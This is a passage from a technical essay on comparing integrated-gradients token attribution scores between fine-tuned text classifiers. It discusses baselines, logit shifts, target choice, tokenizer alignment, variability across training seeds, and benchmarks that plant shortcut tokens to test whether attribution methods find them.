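After full fine-tuning, "lovely" has a different vector in each model, and the baseline token's vector may also have changed. The paths then start and end at different points, so the two scores no longer belong to a single function D. The equation for the total still holds, because completeness holds for each model separately and we can still compare their outputs for the same text and baseline text. However, the division of that total among the words no longer has a simple meaning.

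Let d be the distance a token's embedding travels from the baseline, and g its average slope along the path. Its score is d · g, and the difference between the models is

d_B · g_B − d_A · g_A = (d_B − d_A) · (g_A + g_B)/2 + (g_B − g_A) · (d_A + d_B)/2

The first term on the right comes from the change in the embedding, and the second from the change in how the later layers use it. Suppose the embedding is a single number and the baseline is zero. If the embedding goes from 1 to 2 while the slope stays at 3, the score doubles from 3 to 6, as it would if the slope had doubled and the embedding had stayed the same. If the embedding goes from 1 to 2 and the slope falls from 3 to 1.5, the score stays at 3. The two terms are then 2.25 and −2.25, so two sizeable changes cancel and the output stays the same.

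Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) deliberately produced such a misleading difference in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They trained a network on images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then made a second network for the same images with values from −1 to 0, adjusting the first-layer biases to keep every prediction identical. With a baseline of zeros, IG gave the two networks different maps, because zero is black in one encoding and white in the other. With a black image as the baseline in both encodings, the maps matched. A shift m applied to both the input x and the baseline x′ cancels in their difference, (x + m) − (x′ + m), but it remains if the baseline is fixed at zero.

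For text models whose embeddings have changed, a baseline token is preferable to a vector of zeros. If each model looks up the mask token in its own embedding table, any shift common to all tokens cancels when the baseline is subtracted from the input. Each token's score, summed over the embedding dimensions, also stays the same if fine-tuning multiplies every embedding by the same invertible matrix and the later layers undo this. The path from baseline to input is still straight, and the matrix in the difference between them cancels its inverse in the gradient.

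Real fine-tuning is unlikely to shift every embedding in the same way. A training text produces gradients only for the embeddings of its own words, so the embedding of "lovely" can change while that of "mask" does not. Kindermans and colleagues also tested a shift that varied across pixels in a checkerboard pattern, and the black baseline failed there too.

### Swapping the embeddings

A user can test how much the changed embeddings matter by combining parts of the two models. This means copying the reference model's whole embedding block (words, positions, segments and normalisation) into the updated model, then doing the reverse, and running all four combinations on the same texts. For the one-number embedding, two invented cases give these outputs:

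| Embedding | Later layers | Embedding 1 → 1.02, slope 3 → 2 | Embedding 1 → 2, slope 3 → 1.5 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Reference | Reference | 3.00 | 3.0 |
| Updated | Reference | 3.06 | 6.0 |
| Reference | Updated | 2.00 | 1.5 |
| Updated | Updated | 2.04 | 3.0 |

In the case with the small embedding change, swapping the embeddings alters the output by only 2 percent. The user can then score both sets of later layers from the reference embeddings, and the identity holds exactly for that pair. The hybrid, which combines the reference embeddings with the updated later layers, is close to the updated model but not identical to it.

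In the other case, both real models output 3, while the hybrids output 6 and 1.5. The embeddings and the later layers have changed together, and scores for a hybrid would describe a model that nobody uses. A poor result from the swap is therefore a reason not to interpret individual score differences as changes in use.

The swap requires both models to have the same token list in the same order and the same embedding size. In practice, they must also descend from the same pretrained model. Many generative models also use the embedding table to compute their output logits, and the swap must leave the table used for that step unchanged. LoRA models with frozen embeddings need no swap.

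### Adding the same number to every logit

Even with shared embeddings, a single logit is a risky target. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that we can add any function g(x) to all the logits without changing the probabilities:

exp(z(k) + g(x)) / Σⱼ exp(z(j) + g(x)) = exp(z(k)) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)) = p(k)

The factor exp(g(x)) appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g, and because IG is linear, the IG scores for that logit change by the IG scores of g.

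Let x₁ now stand for "lovely" and x₂ for "film", with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). Model B is model A with 2x₂ added to both logits:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Positive logit | x₁ | x₁ + 2x₂ |
| Negative logit | −x₁ | −x₁ + 2x₂ |
| Scores of "lovely" and "film", positive logit | 1 and 0 | 1 and 2 |
| Scores of "lovely" and "film", logit difference | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |

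The token "film" has no effect on any probability in either model, but scores computed from the positive logit make B appear to rely mainly on it. Implementation invariance doesn't prevent this, because the two models compute the same probabilities but different logits.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, modified VGG19, an image classifier, by adding ten times the activity in one corner of its last pooling layer to every logit. Maps computed from the logits then highlighted the upper left corner of the image, whether the target was a football, a maze or a dog, while maps computed from the probabilities stayed the same. They used a different attribution method, Grad-CAM, but the algebra is the same for IG. They also show that the gradient of the training loss with respect to the added term is zero, so further training would not remove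 it.

That was deliberate tampering, but ordinary fine-tuning can also leave a shared shift. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) derives the slope of the usual training loss for each logit, which is p(k) − 1 for the correct class and p(k) for the others. These slopes add up to zero, so in a BERT classifier, plain gradient descent leaves the average row of the final matrix W at its random starting values. The average logit depends on that row, so two runs with different seeds will have different shared shifts. These are probably small, because W usually starts close to zero.

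Nobody seems to have fully explained how large the shifts are in practice. Srinivas and Fleuret were puzzled that logit gradients look meaningful, since nothing in training forces them to. They suggest that the logits also carry information about how typical an input is of its class, and their image experiments support this. If the same is true of text classifiers, fine-tuning on festival reviews could change the logit scores by making the model treat reviews containing "slow" as more typical of their class, without changing its choice between positive and negative.

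### Which target to use

For two classes, every alternative to the single logit depends only on the difference between the logits, so a shared shift cancels. The alternatives differ in how strongly they count the parts of the path where the model is already confident:

| Target | Slope, as a multiple of the logit difference's slope | Multiple at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---:|
| Probability, p | p(1 − p) | 0.0475 |
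| Log-probability, log p | 1 − p | 0.05 |
| Log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)) | 1 | 1 |

With two classes, the log-odds equal the logit difference. Suppose both models give a probability of 0.50 at the baseline, and the review raises it to 0.95 in model A and 0.99 in model B. The probability scores add up to 0.45 and 0.49, which makes the models look alike, but the log-odds scores add up to 2.94 and 4.60. Probability is suited to studying decisions near a threshold, and log-odds to studying how much evidence each word supplies.

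Lerma and Lucas favour probabilities for IG, because its path passes through regions where the gradient has not yet vanished. But *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that, in tests on images, path methods located the relevant region better with logits. The two don't quite conflict, since the benchmark tested how well a map finds a region, not whether two models' maps are comparable. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that a Grad-CAM map for a probability is a weighted sum of differences between the chosen class's logit map and those of the other classes. The logit difference is the safer default for comparing classifiers, because it also removes the shift shared by all classes but omits these weights, which would differ between two models with different confidence.

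With three or more classes, the user has to choose what to compare a class with. The difference between the "sport" and "politics" logits ignores "business", whereas the log-odds of "sport" compare it with all the other classes together. Either target works if it is used for both models. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) used a fixed pair of answers in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, a study of why language models change their answers. Their target was the log-ratio of the probabilities of one true and one wrong answer, regardless of which answer the model would currently give. They scored neurons and attention heads instead of tokens, but the reason for fixing the pair is the same.

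### Predicted classes and maxima

According to *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022), most earlier studies computed token scores for the model's top prediction. Seldon's software guide, *Integrated gradients for transformers models*, does this by passing each text's predicted class as the target. This is reasonable for one model, but when two models disagree, it compares the evidence for "positive" in one with the evidence for "negative" in the other. If the target is the difference between the two logits, evidence for one class is exactly the negative of evidence for the other. Suppose model A predicts "positive", model B predicts "negative", and a word contributes 1.0 towards "positive" in both. The word would score 1.0 in A and −1.0 in B, so subtracting A's score from B's would give −2.0 even though both models use the word in the same way.

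The same problem is harder to see in the code in Captum's question-answering tutorial. Its target is the largest start logit over all positions in the text, and the position of that logit can differ between models. It can even change along a single model's path from the baseline to the real text. Suppose positions 13 and 14 have logits of 5 and 4 for the real text but 1 and 3 at the baseline. The scores for the maximum add up to 5 − 3 = 2, while those for position 13 add up to 5 − 1 = 4.

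The remedy is to use the same class or position for both models. It can be the correct label, the reference model's prediction or, as in Hemmat and Fatemi's work, the updated model's prediction. When the models disagree, the conclusion may depend on this choice, so this is worth checking.

Comparing generative models requires defining what counts as "the same answer". *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) scored the first token of the next word in a story. In Llama-2 and Phi-2, this token was sometimes an empty string, so the researchers used the second. If the next word is "lovely", the first token may be "love", which could also begin "loved" or "loveless", so its logit isn't specific to "lovely". *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) handled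 variation in single-token answers by pooling the probabilities of different spellings of "HIGH" and of "LOW", then taking the log-odds between the two groups.

### Different tokenizers and templates

Two models with different tokenizers don't share a list of input numbers, so the identity cannot hold for their words. We can only compare how each model divides its own change in output among the words.

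Wang, Hou and colleagues (*ABLE*, 2026) aligned the scores of 239 language models to make them comparable. They spread each token's score evenly over its characters, then added up the character scores in each word, counting each space as part of the word before it. This preserves each text's total score. The even spread affects the word scores only when a token crosses a word boundary, and in that case it is a guess. Wang and colleagues note that the method may not suit code or languages written without spaces.

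*Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) also adds up the scores of a word's pieces, but *Learning to Explain* (2026) uses the highest piece score as the word's score. Under the second method, a word split into more pieces has more chances of a high score, which complicates comparison between models that split words differently.

Aligning the tokens does not correct differences between the baselines. If "lovely" is one token in A and two in B, it is replaced by one mask in A and two in B, so B's baseline still reveals something about the word's length. Deleting whole words avoids this problem. Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales*, removed one word at a time from building regulations and measured the change in the log-probability of a fixed program. Each score is a difference between outputs for two texts, so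 scores can be compared even when the models' embeddings or tokenizers differ. Unlike integrated gradients, however, this method does not guarantee completeness.

Templates raise a similar difficulty because a chat model normally takes input with markers around the user's message, unlike the pretrained model it came from. Using the same template for both keeps the inputs identical, as the identity requires, but gives one model a format it doesn't normally take. Using each model's own template is more natural, but part of the difference in scores may then come from the template. Template tokens score zero if the baseline keeps them in place, but they still influence the scores of the other words. Running the updated model with both templates shows how large this influence is.

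### Raw scores, shares and ranks

Suppose fine-tuning only makes a classifier more confident, so that its logit difference is exactly twice the reference model's for every input. By linearity, every score doubles. The raw score differences then equal the reference model's own scores, which could be read as the updated model relying more on each word. Each word does move the log-odds twice as far, but the model still predicts the same class for every input.

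If model B's logit difference is c times that of reference model A across many texts, a user can subtract c times A's scores instead. The result is the IG score for F_B − c × F_A, so it still satisfies completeness. In the example, c is 2 and the subtraction leaves nothing.

Shares of the total also remove the overall scale. "Lovely" accounts for 100 percent of A's total of 1.8 and 25 percent of B's total of 2.0, while "slow" accounts for −22 percent in A and 60 percent in B. Shares become useless when positive and negative scores nearly cancel. With scores of 2 and −1.9, the total is 0.1 and the shares are 2,000 and −1,900 percent. Shares don't remove baseline drift either. In the earlier example, where only the baseline output moved, the share of "lovely" rose from 67 to 75 percent.

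Cosine similarity compares two whole maps and ignores their size, much as dividing by the L2 norm does. It is 1 for maps with the same proportions and about 0.19 for the maps of A and B. Shi and colleagues used it to compare three versions of one model on 79 regulations. The average was 0.45 between LoRA and a variant that trains on a compressed model, but 0.29 between either of these and full fine-tuning. They coloured the three models' maps of each text on a shared scale, set by the highest score in any of them, so a paler map means weaker effects. Seldon's display code scales each map to its own maximum, which makes a weak map look as strong as any other.

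A pattern of scores over thousands of words can identify related models even when the difference for any one word is unreliable. Wang and colleagues used gradient times input on 1,200 questions and predicted with 87 percent accuracy whether two models had a documented relationship, compared with 82 percent for the best alternative. The test sets were small, about 27 pairs each, and similar training data can also produce similar patterns.

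Ranks discard the most information. Rescaling the scores doesn't change them, and they require only that both models score the same list of words, so they are often the only comparison possible when the tokenizers differ. But a rank can change because two tiny scores swapped places, and the user must choose whether to rank by signed score or by absolute size. In A, "slow" ranks last of the five words by signed score and second by absolute size. In B it ranks first by both, so it rises four places by signed score and one by absolute size.

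## How far do scores differ between models that make the same predictions?

Two models with the same embeddings, baseline and target can still get different scores because of randomness in training. If retraining classifier A with a new seed could move the score of "slow" by 1.6, we couldn't infer anything about B's training data from the gap of 1.6 between A and B. We can measure how large such shifts are by training the same model twice.

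### Training the same classifier twice

*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021) compares scores between pairs of models trained identically except for the random starting weights of the classification head. The study used four pretrained encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller, distilled version of each) and four datasets: single sentences from film reviews (SST2), whole film reviews (IMDB), financial headlines, and biographies to sort by profession. The researchers added a head of two new layers to each encoder and trained every combination of encoder and dataset twice. Each pair gave the same label to 88 to 98 percent of test texts, and the researchers compared scores only on those texts.

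They measured overlap by taking the 25 percent of tokens with the highest scores in each map, then dividing the number of tokens in both sets by the number in at least one. In one of their examples, scored with plain gradients, two BERT models labelled a review of "a deftly wrought suspense yarn" as positive. One model's top six tokens included "substance", "coloring" and "movie", and the other's included "heart", "suspense" and both pieces of "deftly". The sets shared only "at" and "yarn", two tokens out of ten, so the overlap was 20 percent.

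A third model served as a contrast. It was the first trained model with its head reset to random weights, so it could no longer do the task. The averages over all 16 combinations were:

| Method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy inputs) | 67% | 64% |
| IG | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

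SHAP estimates Shapley values by replacing many different sets of words and recording how the output changes. Of the four methods, only SHAP produced maps that clearly separated a trained model from an untrained one.

For comparison, choosing tokens at random would give an overlap of about 1/7, or 14 percent. In a text of n tokens, two random sets of n/4 tokens share n/16 tokens on average and together cover n/4 + n/4 − n/16 = 7n/16. The measure also drops quickly as the sets diverge. Two sets of six tokens with four in common have an overlap of only 50 percent, because eight tokens are in at least one set. An overlap of 56 percent means that the two models shared roughly 72 percent of their top tokens. That is far more than random choice would give, but more than a quarter of each model's top tokens still differed because of chance variation between runs.

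The averages also hide large differences between encoders:

| Encoder | IG, two trained | IG, trained and untrained | SHAP, two trained | SHAP, trained and untrained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT | 53% | 42% | 65% | 24% |
| RoBERTa | 40% | 50% | 60% | 46% |
| DistilBERT | 74% | 58% | 70% | 20% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 59% | 49% | 63% | 27% |

IG maps from two trained models overlapped more than those from a trained and an untrained model in 13 of the 16 combinations, and all three exceptions involved RoBERTa. In one exception, the untrained RoBERTa model for IMDB almost never changed its label, no matter which words the researchers removed, and its IG maps overlapped 75 percent with the trained model's. Without that combination, the average IG overlap is 58 percent for two trained models and 48 percent for a trained and an untrained model.

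### Why the untrained model's maps look familiar

"Untrained" is a slightly misleading name, because the model used the same pretrained encoder as the first trained model, including any layers tuned during training. Zafar and colleagues tuned either none of the encoder's layers or the last two, depending on which gave better validation accuracy. Where they tuned two, those layers differed between the two trained models but were the same in the untrained model and the first trained model. So the untrained model shared at least as much of its encoder with the first trained model as the second trained model did.

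Reducing each token's scores to their L2 norm probably contributed too. The baseline was the embedding of the unknown token, and every IG score includes the distance between the token's embedding and this baseline. Since the embeddings never changed, these distances were the same in all three models, and a token far from the baseline tends to get a large norm even if the gradients are little better than noise. This can't be the whole explanation, because plain gradients don't include this distance and overlapped even more. But it does make 14 percent too low a threshold for norms, since two models with the same embeddings could exceed it without having learned anything in common.

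Because the norm drops the sign, two runs could also disagree about whether "slow" counts for or against the film and still overlap perfectly.

### What better than random means

Zafar and colleagues also removed tokens in order of their scores, replacing each with the unknown token, until the model's label changed. They called the share of tokens removed the infidelity, which should be low for a good method. For the trained models, infidelity averaged 44 percent with IG and 62 percent with a random order. For the untrained models, the averages were 39 percent and 47 percent, and IG had the lower infidelity in 13 of the 16 cases.

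The researchers count this as a failed test, on the grounds that scores for an untrained model should be no better than random. I

 think the result is less damning than that.

When a pretrained encoder has an untrained head, the predicted label still depends on some tokens more than others. A faithful method should identify those tokens whether or not the predictions are useful. If the scores beat a random order, that is evidence that they track the model's output, but not that the model has learned the task.

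Comparing fidelity between models requires a separate random baseline for each one, because some models change their labels more easily than others. Measured against each model's own random order, IG's advantage is 19 points for the trained models and 7 for the untrained ones, although IG seems to explain the untrained models better from the raw figures alone (39 percent against 44 percent).

### Why another study found more agreement

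Wu and Ong (2021), in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They fine-tuned BERT twice on each of four sentiment datasets and found correlations of 0.73 to 0.91 between the two models' token scores. They concluded that random initialisation has a limited effect on the scores. They tested plain gradients, gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), but not IG. LRP passes a prediction's score back through the network layer by layer.

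Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from their different measures of agreement. If two models' scores followed a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.8 would mean an overlap of only about 51 percent between their top quarters. By the same conversion, correlations of 0.73 to 0.91 correspond to overlaps of roughly 45 to 64 percent, and the 56 percent for IG is within that range. The only method and model that both studies tested is plain gradients on BERT. Zafar and colleagues, whose paper is the more pessimistic, found at least as much agreement there as Wu and Ong did. They measured overlaps of 63 to 76 percent, while Wu and Ong's correlations of 0.81 to 0.91 convert to about 52 to 64 percent.

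Real scores are more lopsided than a normal distribution, which can widen the gap between correlation and overlap. Suppose that in an eight-token review, "lovely" scores 10 in both models and every other token scores 1, except that "the" scores 1.1 in one model and "film" scores 1.1 in the other. The correlation is above 0.99, but the top quarter for each model is two tokens, and only "lovely" is in both. That is one shared token out of three, an overlap of 33 percent. The measures differ because correlation mostly reflects the few large scores, while overlap depends heavily on tokens near the cut-off.

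In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) fine-tuned DistilBERT on SST2 with five seeds and used attention weights as token scores. The average rank correlation between seeds was 0.96, yet 14.5 percent of neighbouring token pairs had an unstable order, including the pair "not" and "bad".

The effect of text length is unclear. Wu and Ong found lower correlations for long reviews than for short ones. In the other study, average IG overlap was higher for whole IMDB reviews (63 percent) than for SST2 sentences (53 percent).

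### When one word decides the label

How far scores differ also depends on the data. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, tested this by fine-tuning 200 models per task, each with its own seed, and computing LRP scores for texts on which all the selected models agreed. The scores were almost perfectly stable across models in a task where every ten-word sentence contained either "John" or "James" and the name alone decided the class.

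They then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. The models still classified every sentence correctly, but stability in that class fell to about 0.7. Only words that are present can receive a token score, and no word in those sentences was evidence for the label.

The reported correlation is between one model's scores and the average scores of the others, so it is higher than the correlation between two individual models. If any two models correlate at r, each will correlate with the average of many others at about √r. A reported value of 0.7 therefore means a correlation of about 0.5 between individual models.

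Loncour and colleagues also found large differences in score stability between realistic tasks. Scores were more stable for models that separated astrophysics abstracts from number theory abstracts than for models that separated news reports from opinion pieces. They suggest this is because the sciences have more distinctive vocabularies, though the texts also differed in length and language.

### Should the scores agree?

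Zafar and colleagues designed their comparison to test implementation invariance, the axiom that models computing the same function receive the same scores. IG satisfies this axiom by construction, so a difference in scores can only show that the two models compute different functions. The models already disagreed on 2 to 12 percent of test texts, and their agreement on the rest does not mean they compute the same function.

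Suppose that in a set of reviews the words "tour" and "force" occur only in the phrase "tour de force". Let x₁ be 1 if "tour" is present and x₂ be 1 if "force" is present. One training run produces the model x₁ and another produces x₂:

| | Model that reads "tour" | Model that reads "force" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Output with both words | 1 | 1 |
| Output with neither word | 0 | 0 |
| IG scores of "tour" and "force" | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
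| Output for "a force in cinema" | 0 | 1 |

The two models make the same prediction for every review in the dataset, but their highest-scoring words never match. Both sets of scores are correct, so a method that gave the two models the same scores would be wrong about at least one of them. It also would not show that their predictions will differ on "a force in cinema".

Caraker and colleagues proved a theorem about this situation, with a computer-checked proof. If one good model relies more on "tour" and another relies more on "force", no single ranking can place one word above the other and reflect both models. Either the ranking must change from model to model, or the two words must tie. The theorem applies only when the cues are nearly interchangeable. In a set of loan data, the researchers found correlated features whose order stayed stable because one feature in each pair was clearly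 more useful.

Film reviews contain many near-interchangeable cues, since a critic who writes "lovely" often writes "charming" too. Zafar and colleagues suggest this redundancy as a cause of their results, and the near-perfect stability on the "John" and "James" task fits that explanation. The problem also occurs outside text. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of research on equally good models, reports that they often produce conflicting feature scores, and *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) treats such disagreement as established for models that take gene activity as input.

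Some of this variation may come from the scoring method rather than the models. On the same texts, the pairs of trained RoBERTa models overlapped by 40 percent according to IG and 60 percent according to SHAP. SHAP's random sampling should reduce its overlap, so the lower figure for IG suggests that IG itself caused some of the disagreement. IG used 50 steps, which may be too few. Deleting "tour" from the input of both models would show whether the difference in their scores for that word is real, because only the model that uses the word should change its prediction.

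### Can the scores be made more stable?

*More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) proposes scoring whole sentences by adding up the IG scores of their tokens. This raised the overlap between two trained models for most film reviews and medical abstracts, by up to 23 percentage points, but not for Wikipedia articles of more than a hundred sentences. It also raised the overlap with an untrained model in 10 of 12 cases, so the gain may have little to do with what the models learned. Chance overlap is also higher when there are few units. For example, if the top quarter is two of eight sentences, random choice gives an average overlap of 18 percent.

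Adding scores does help when the words are redundant with each other. In the "tour de force" example, the two words' scores add up to 1 in both models. By completeness, that total cannot depend on which word a model relies on. Someone comparing classifiers could therefore start with the total for a phrase, or for a list of words of praise, before comparing single words.

Another approach is to change the training. In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, Li, He and colleagues (2023) penalised models whose outputs changed sharply under small changes to the input, and trained the models' attention to match IG scores. Across four initialisations, the average overlap between pairs of models rose from 36 to 49 percent, while overlap with an untrained model stayed at about 20 percent. This pattern is better than the one for sentences. However, they measured overlap using attention-based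 scores, which the training had directly shaped, rather than IG scores. The technique also can't help someone compare two existing models, because it replaces them with different ones.

### Using seeds as a yardstick

The difference between two models' IG scores has to be judged against the difference between repeated runs of the same model, using the same texts, scoring settings and measure. For example, if classifiers A and B overlap by 50 percent but two runs of A overlap by only 56 percent, the scores are very weak evidence that A and B work differently.

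For example, suppose we train each classifier three times and get these invented scores for "slow":

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifier A | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Classifier B | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The original pair of models differed by 1.6, but the averages differ by 0.8. There are 20 ways to divide six runs into two labelled groups of three, and two of them give B a lead of at least 0.8. If the training data made no difference, a lead this large would turn up about one time in ten. Even the most extreme result has a probability of 1 in 20 with three runs per group, which four runs per group would lower to 1 in 70. Searching thousands of words for the largest difference requires an even stricter threshold.

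Some researchers already repeat their training before they interpret token scores. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) looks for words that make test questions unfairly hard for some groups. It fine-tuned each of its models with a second seed because its authors suspected that chance could heavily influence the scores. Two runs can expose a serious problem, but they give only one estimate of how much the scores vary.

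How much the scores differ also depends on which sources of randomness the seed controls. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained 100 small networks for each source. On tabular data, changing the starting weights reduced the overlap of IG maps more than changing the data order or dropout choices did. On images, the effects of the sources differed much less. Fine-tuning starts most of a transformer's weights from fixed pretrained values, so the relative effects may be different there, and changing all the sources together is the safer test. Apicella and colleagues recommend reporting how often each feature reaches the top of the ranking across runs, because an average can hide disagreement, as in the "tour de force" example, where the average scores of 1/2 and 1/2 describe neither model.

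This yardstick applies to claims about a training process, such as "Training on festival reviews makes classifiers rely on 'slow'," which need evidence from several runs. "This copy of B relies on 'slow'" is about one set of weights, so it can be true even if no other run would repeat it. A company that has already deployed B may care only about that copy, in which case testing it on a few edited reviews is more useful than another training run.

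## Do the scores find words that are known to decide the prediction?

Scores that stay the same from run to run can still be wrong. If every copy of classifier B gave "slow" the highest score, all the copies might rely on the word, or IG might make the same mistake with each of them. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021, revised in 2022), by Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, shows how scoring methods can disagree about the name "Eastwood" in a film review. For one BERT classifier, the L2 norm of the gradient gives the name the highest score in the sentence, gradient times input and LIME give it the lowest, and IG puts it in between. A developer who suspects that the classifier reacts to famous names can't tell which scores to believe.

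The developer could delete the name and see whether the output changes, but deletion tests tend to favour methods that also work by hiding words. Bastings and colleagues instead planted a rule in the training data, so they knew in advance which words would decide the predictions.

### Planting a rule

The researchers sampled texts from an ordinary dataset, inserted invented tokens at random positions and set each label by a rule, whatever the text said. They added these examples to the original data, which made it 20 percent larger. They tried three rules:

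- Single token: #0 means label 0, and #1 means label 1.
- Token in context: #0 and #1 have these meanings only if a third invented token appears in the same text.
- Ordered pair: #0 and #1 both appear, and whichever comes first gives the label.

For the two-token rules, they also scattered single tokens through some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone did not predict the label. These rules imitate a real shortcut that BERT classifiers learn from IMDB reviews, where they rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10" and neither number is enough by itself.

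The researchers trained two copies each of BERT and an LSTM, one on the mixed data and one on the original data alone. They used SST2 sentences, whole IMDB reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or harmless. On new texts that all contained a planted rule, the models trained on mixed data were at least 99.7 percent accurate, while those trained on the original data scored 50 percent, the same as guessing. The high accuracy must come from the rule. On unmodified texts, planting the rule lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points on average for any dataset, so an ordinary test would hardly reveal the rule.

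Mixing planted and ordinary texts also avoids a problem in the "John" and "James" experiment, where a model could use the absence of "John" as evidence. A model that detected only #1 would have to classify texts containing #0 by their content, and would get about half of them wrong.

### How often IG found the planted words

For each text, the researchers ranked the tokens by their contribution towards the predicted label. Precision is the share of the top places that planted tokens occupy, counting one place for the single-token rule and two for the others. In SST2, a random order would get 0.06 to 0.1. These are the results for BERT, with logits as the target for IG:

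| Method | SST2, single | SST2, context | SST2, order | IMDB, single | IMDB, context | IMDB, order | Toxicity, single | Toxicity, context | Toxicity, order |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IG, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| IG, mask baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| IG, padding baseline | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
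| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |

The mask baseline matches or beats zero vectors in all nine settings and beats padding in eight, but IG with masks still misses the single decisive token in about three of every ten SST2 sentences. LIME, which hides random sets of words 3,000 times and fits a linear model to the outputs, beats IG with masks in eight settings and ties in the ninth. Of all the methods in the table, the L2 norm of a single gradient ranks first in seven settings, ties for first in one and is a close second in the other.

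IG with a zero baseline seems to give the planted token a score of large magnitude in most sentences, but often with the wrong sign. For the single-token rule in SST2, its precision is 0.29 and the planted token's average rank is 16. If the token comes first in 29 percent of sentences, its average rank in the rest must be about (16 − 0.29) / 0.71, or 22. SST2 sentences have about 20 tokens, so the planted token is usually either first or close to last, where the most negative scores are ranked. The mean of the gradient shows the same pattern, while a norm avoids this error because it is never negative.

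A wrong sign is a serious problem for score differences. If fine-tuning teaches a model that #1 means "positive", but the token's score falls from 0 to −2, a reader will conclude that the model learned the opposite.

Bastings and colleagues recommend the L2 norm of the gradient for finding simple token rules in BERT. A norm has no sign, so it doesn't indicate whether a word raises or lowers the model's score. Someone comparing two models could use the norm to find candidate words, use signed IG scores to form a hypothesis about their direction, and then test that hypothesis by editing the text.

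The study did not test the L2 norm of IG's own scores. *DBR* (2025), a method for reducing language models' reliance on shortcuts, uses IG with the L2 norm and a zero baseline, and treats the highest-scoring tokens as shortcuts. That last step would not be justified even with a perfect attribution method, because "lovely" should score highly in a review classifier that uses no shortcuts.

The ranking of methods changes with the type of model. For the LSTM, the L2 norm of the gradient found only about half of the planted tokens under the two-token rules, and its precision for the single token in toxic comments was 0.37. Zero-baseline IG scored between 0.67 and 1.00 across the nine settings. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections may make its gradients less noisy, but they did not test this.

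These figures come from one training run per setting, so another seed could easily reverse a gap such as 0.71 against 0.79. It is much less likely to reverse the advantage of the gradient's L2 norm over its mean, which is large in all nine settings.

### Targets, steps and a curious match

With a mask baseline, using probabilities instead of logits as the target lowered IG's precision for BERT in every setting. For the single token in toxic comments, precision fell from 0.69 to 0.27. This is probably because a probability target gives little weight to the parts of the path where the model is already confident.

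Taking 1,000 steps instead of 100 generally made little difference. With masks and probabilities, precision for the token-in-context rule rose from 0.37 to 0.48 on SST2 and from 0.34 to 0.47 on IMDB, but the other figures for masks changed by at most 0.02. More steps reduce numerical error but can't correct a score that its baseline makes misleading.

In the table, zero-baseline IG and gradient times input have identical precision everywhere. They remain identical with either number of steps and either target. Layer normalisation's insensitivity to a vector's size may explain this. Suppose the vector h entering the normalisation has a mean of zero and a variance of v. At a fraction α of the path, the normalised vector is αh / √(α²v + ε), and its rate of change with α is

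εh / (α²v + ε)^(3/2) ≈ εh / (α³ × v^(3/2))

Each token's contribution at that point is then about 1/α³ times its gradient-times-input score. Averaging over the path multiplies every token's score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same however many steps the software takes. The output also hardly changes between these points, so switching to probabilities rescales all the scores equally.

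The LSTM results fit this explanation, because the LSTM has no layer normalisation and the two methods differ on it. On the ordered pair in SST2, for example, gradient times input gets 0.92 and zero-baseline IG gets 0.83. But the explanation applies to BERT only if the path shrinks the position and segment embeddings along with the word embedding, so it remains a conjecture.

### Names and pronouns as planted cues

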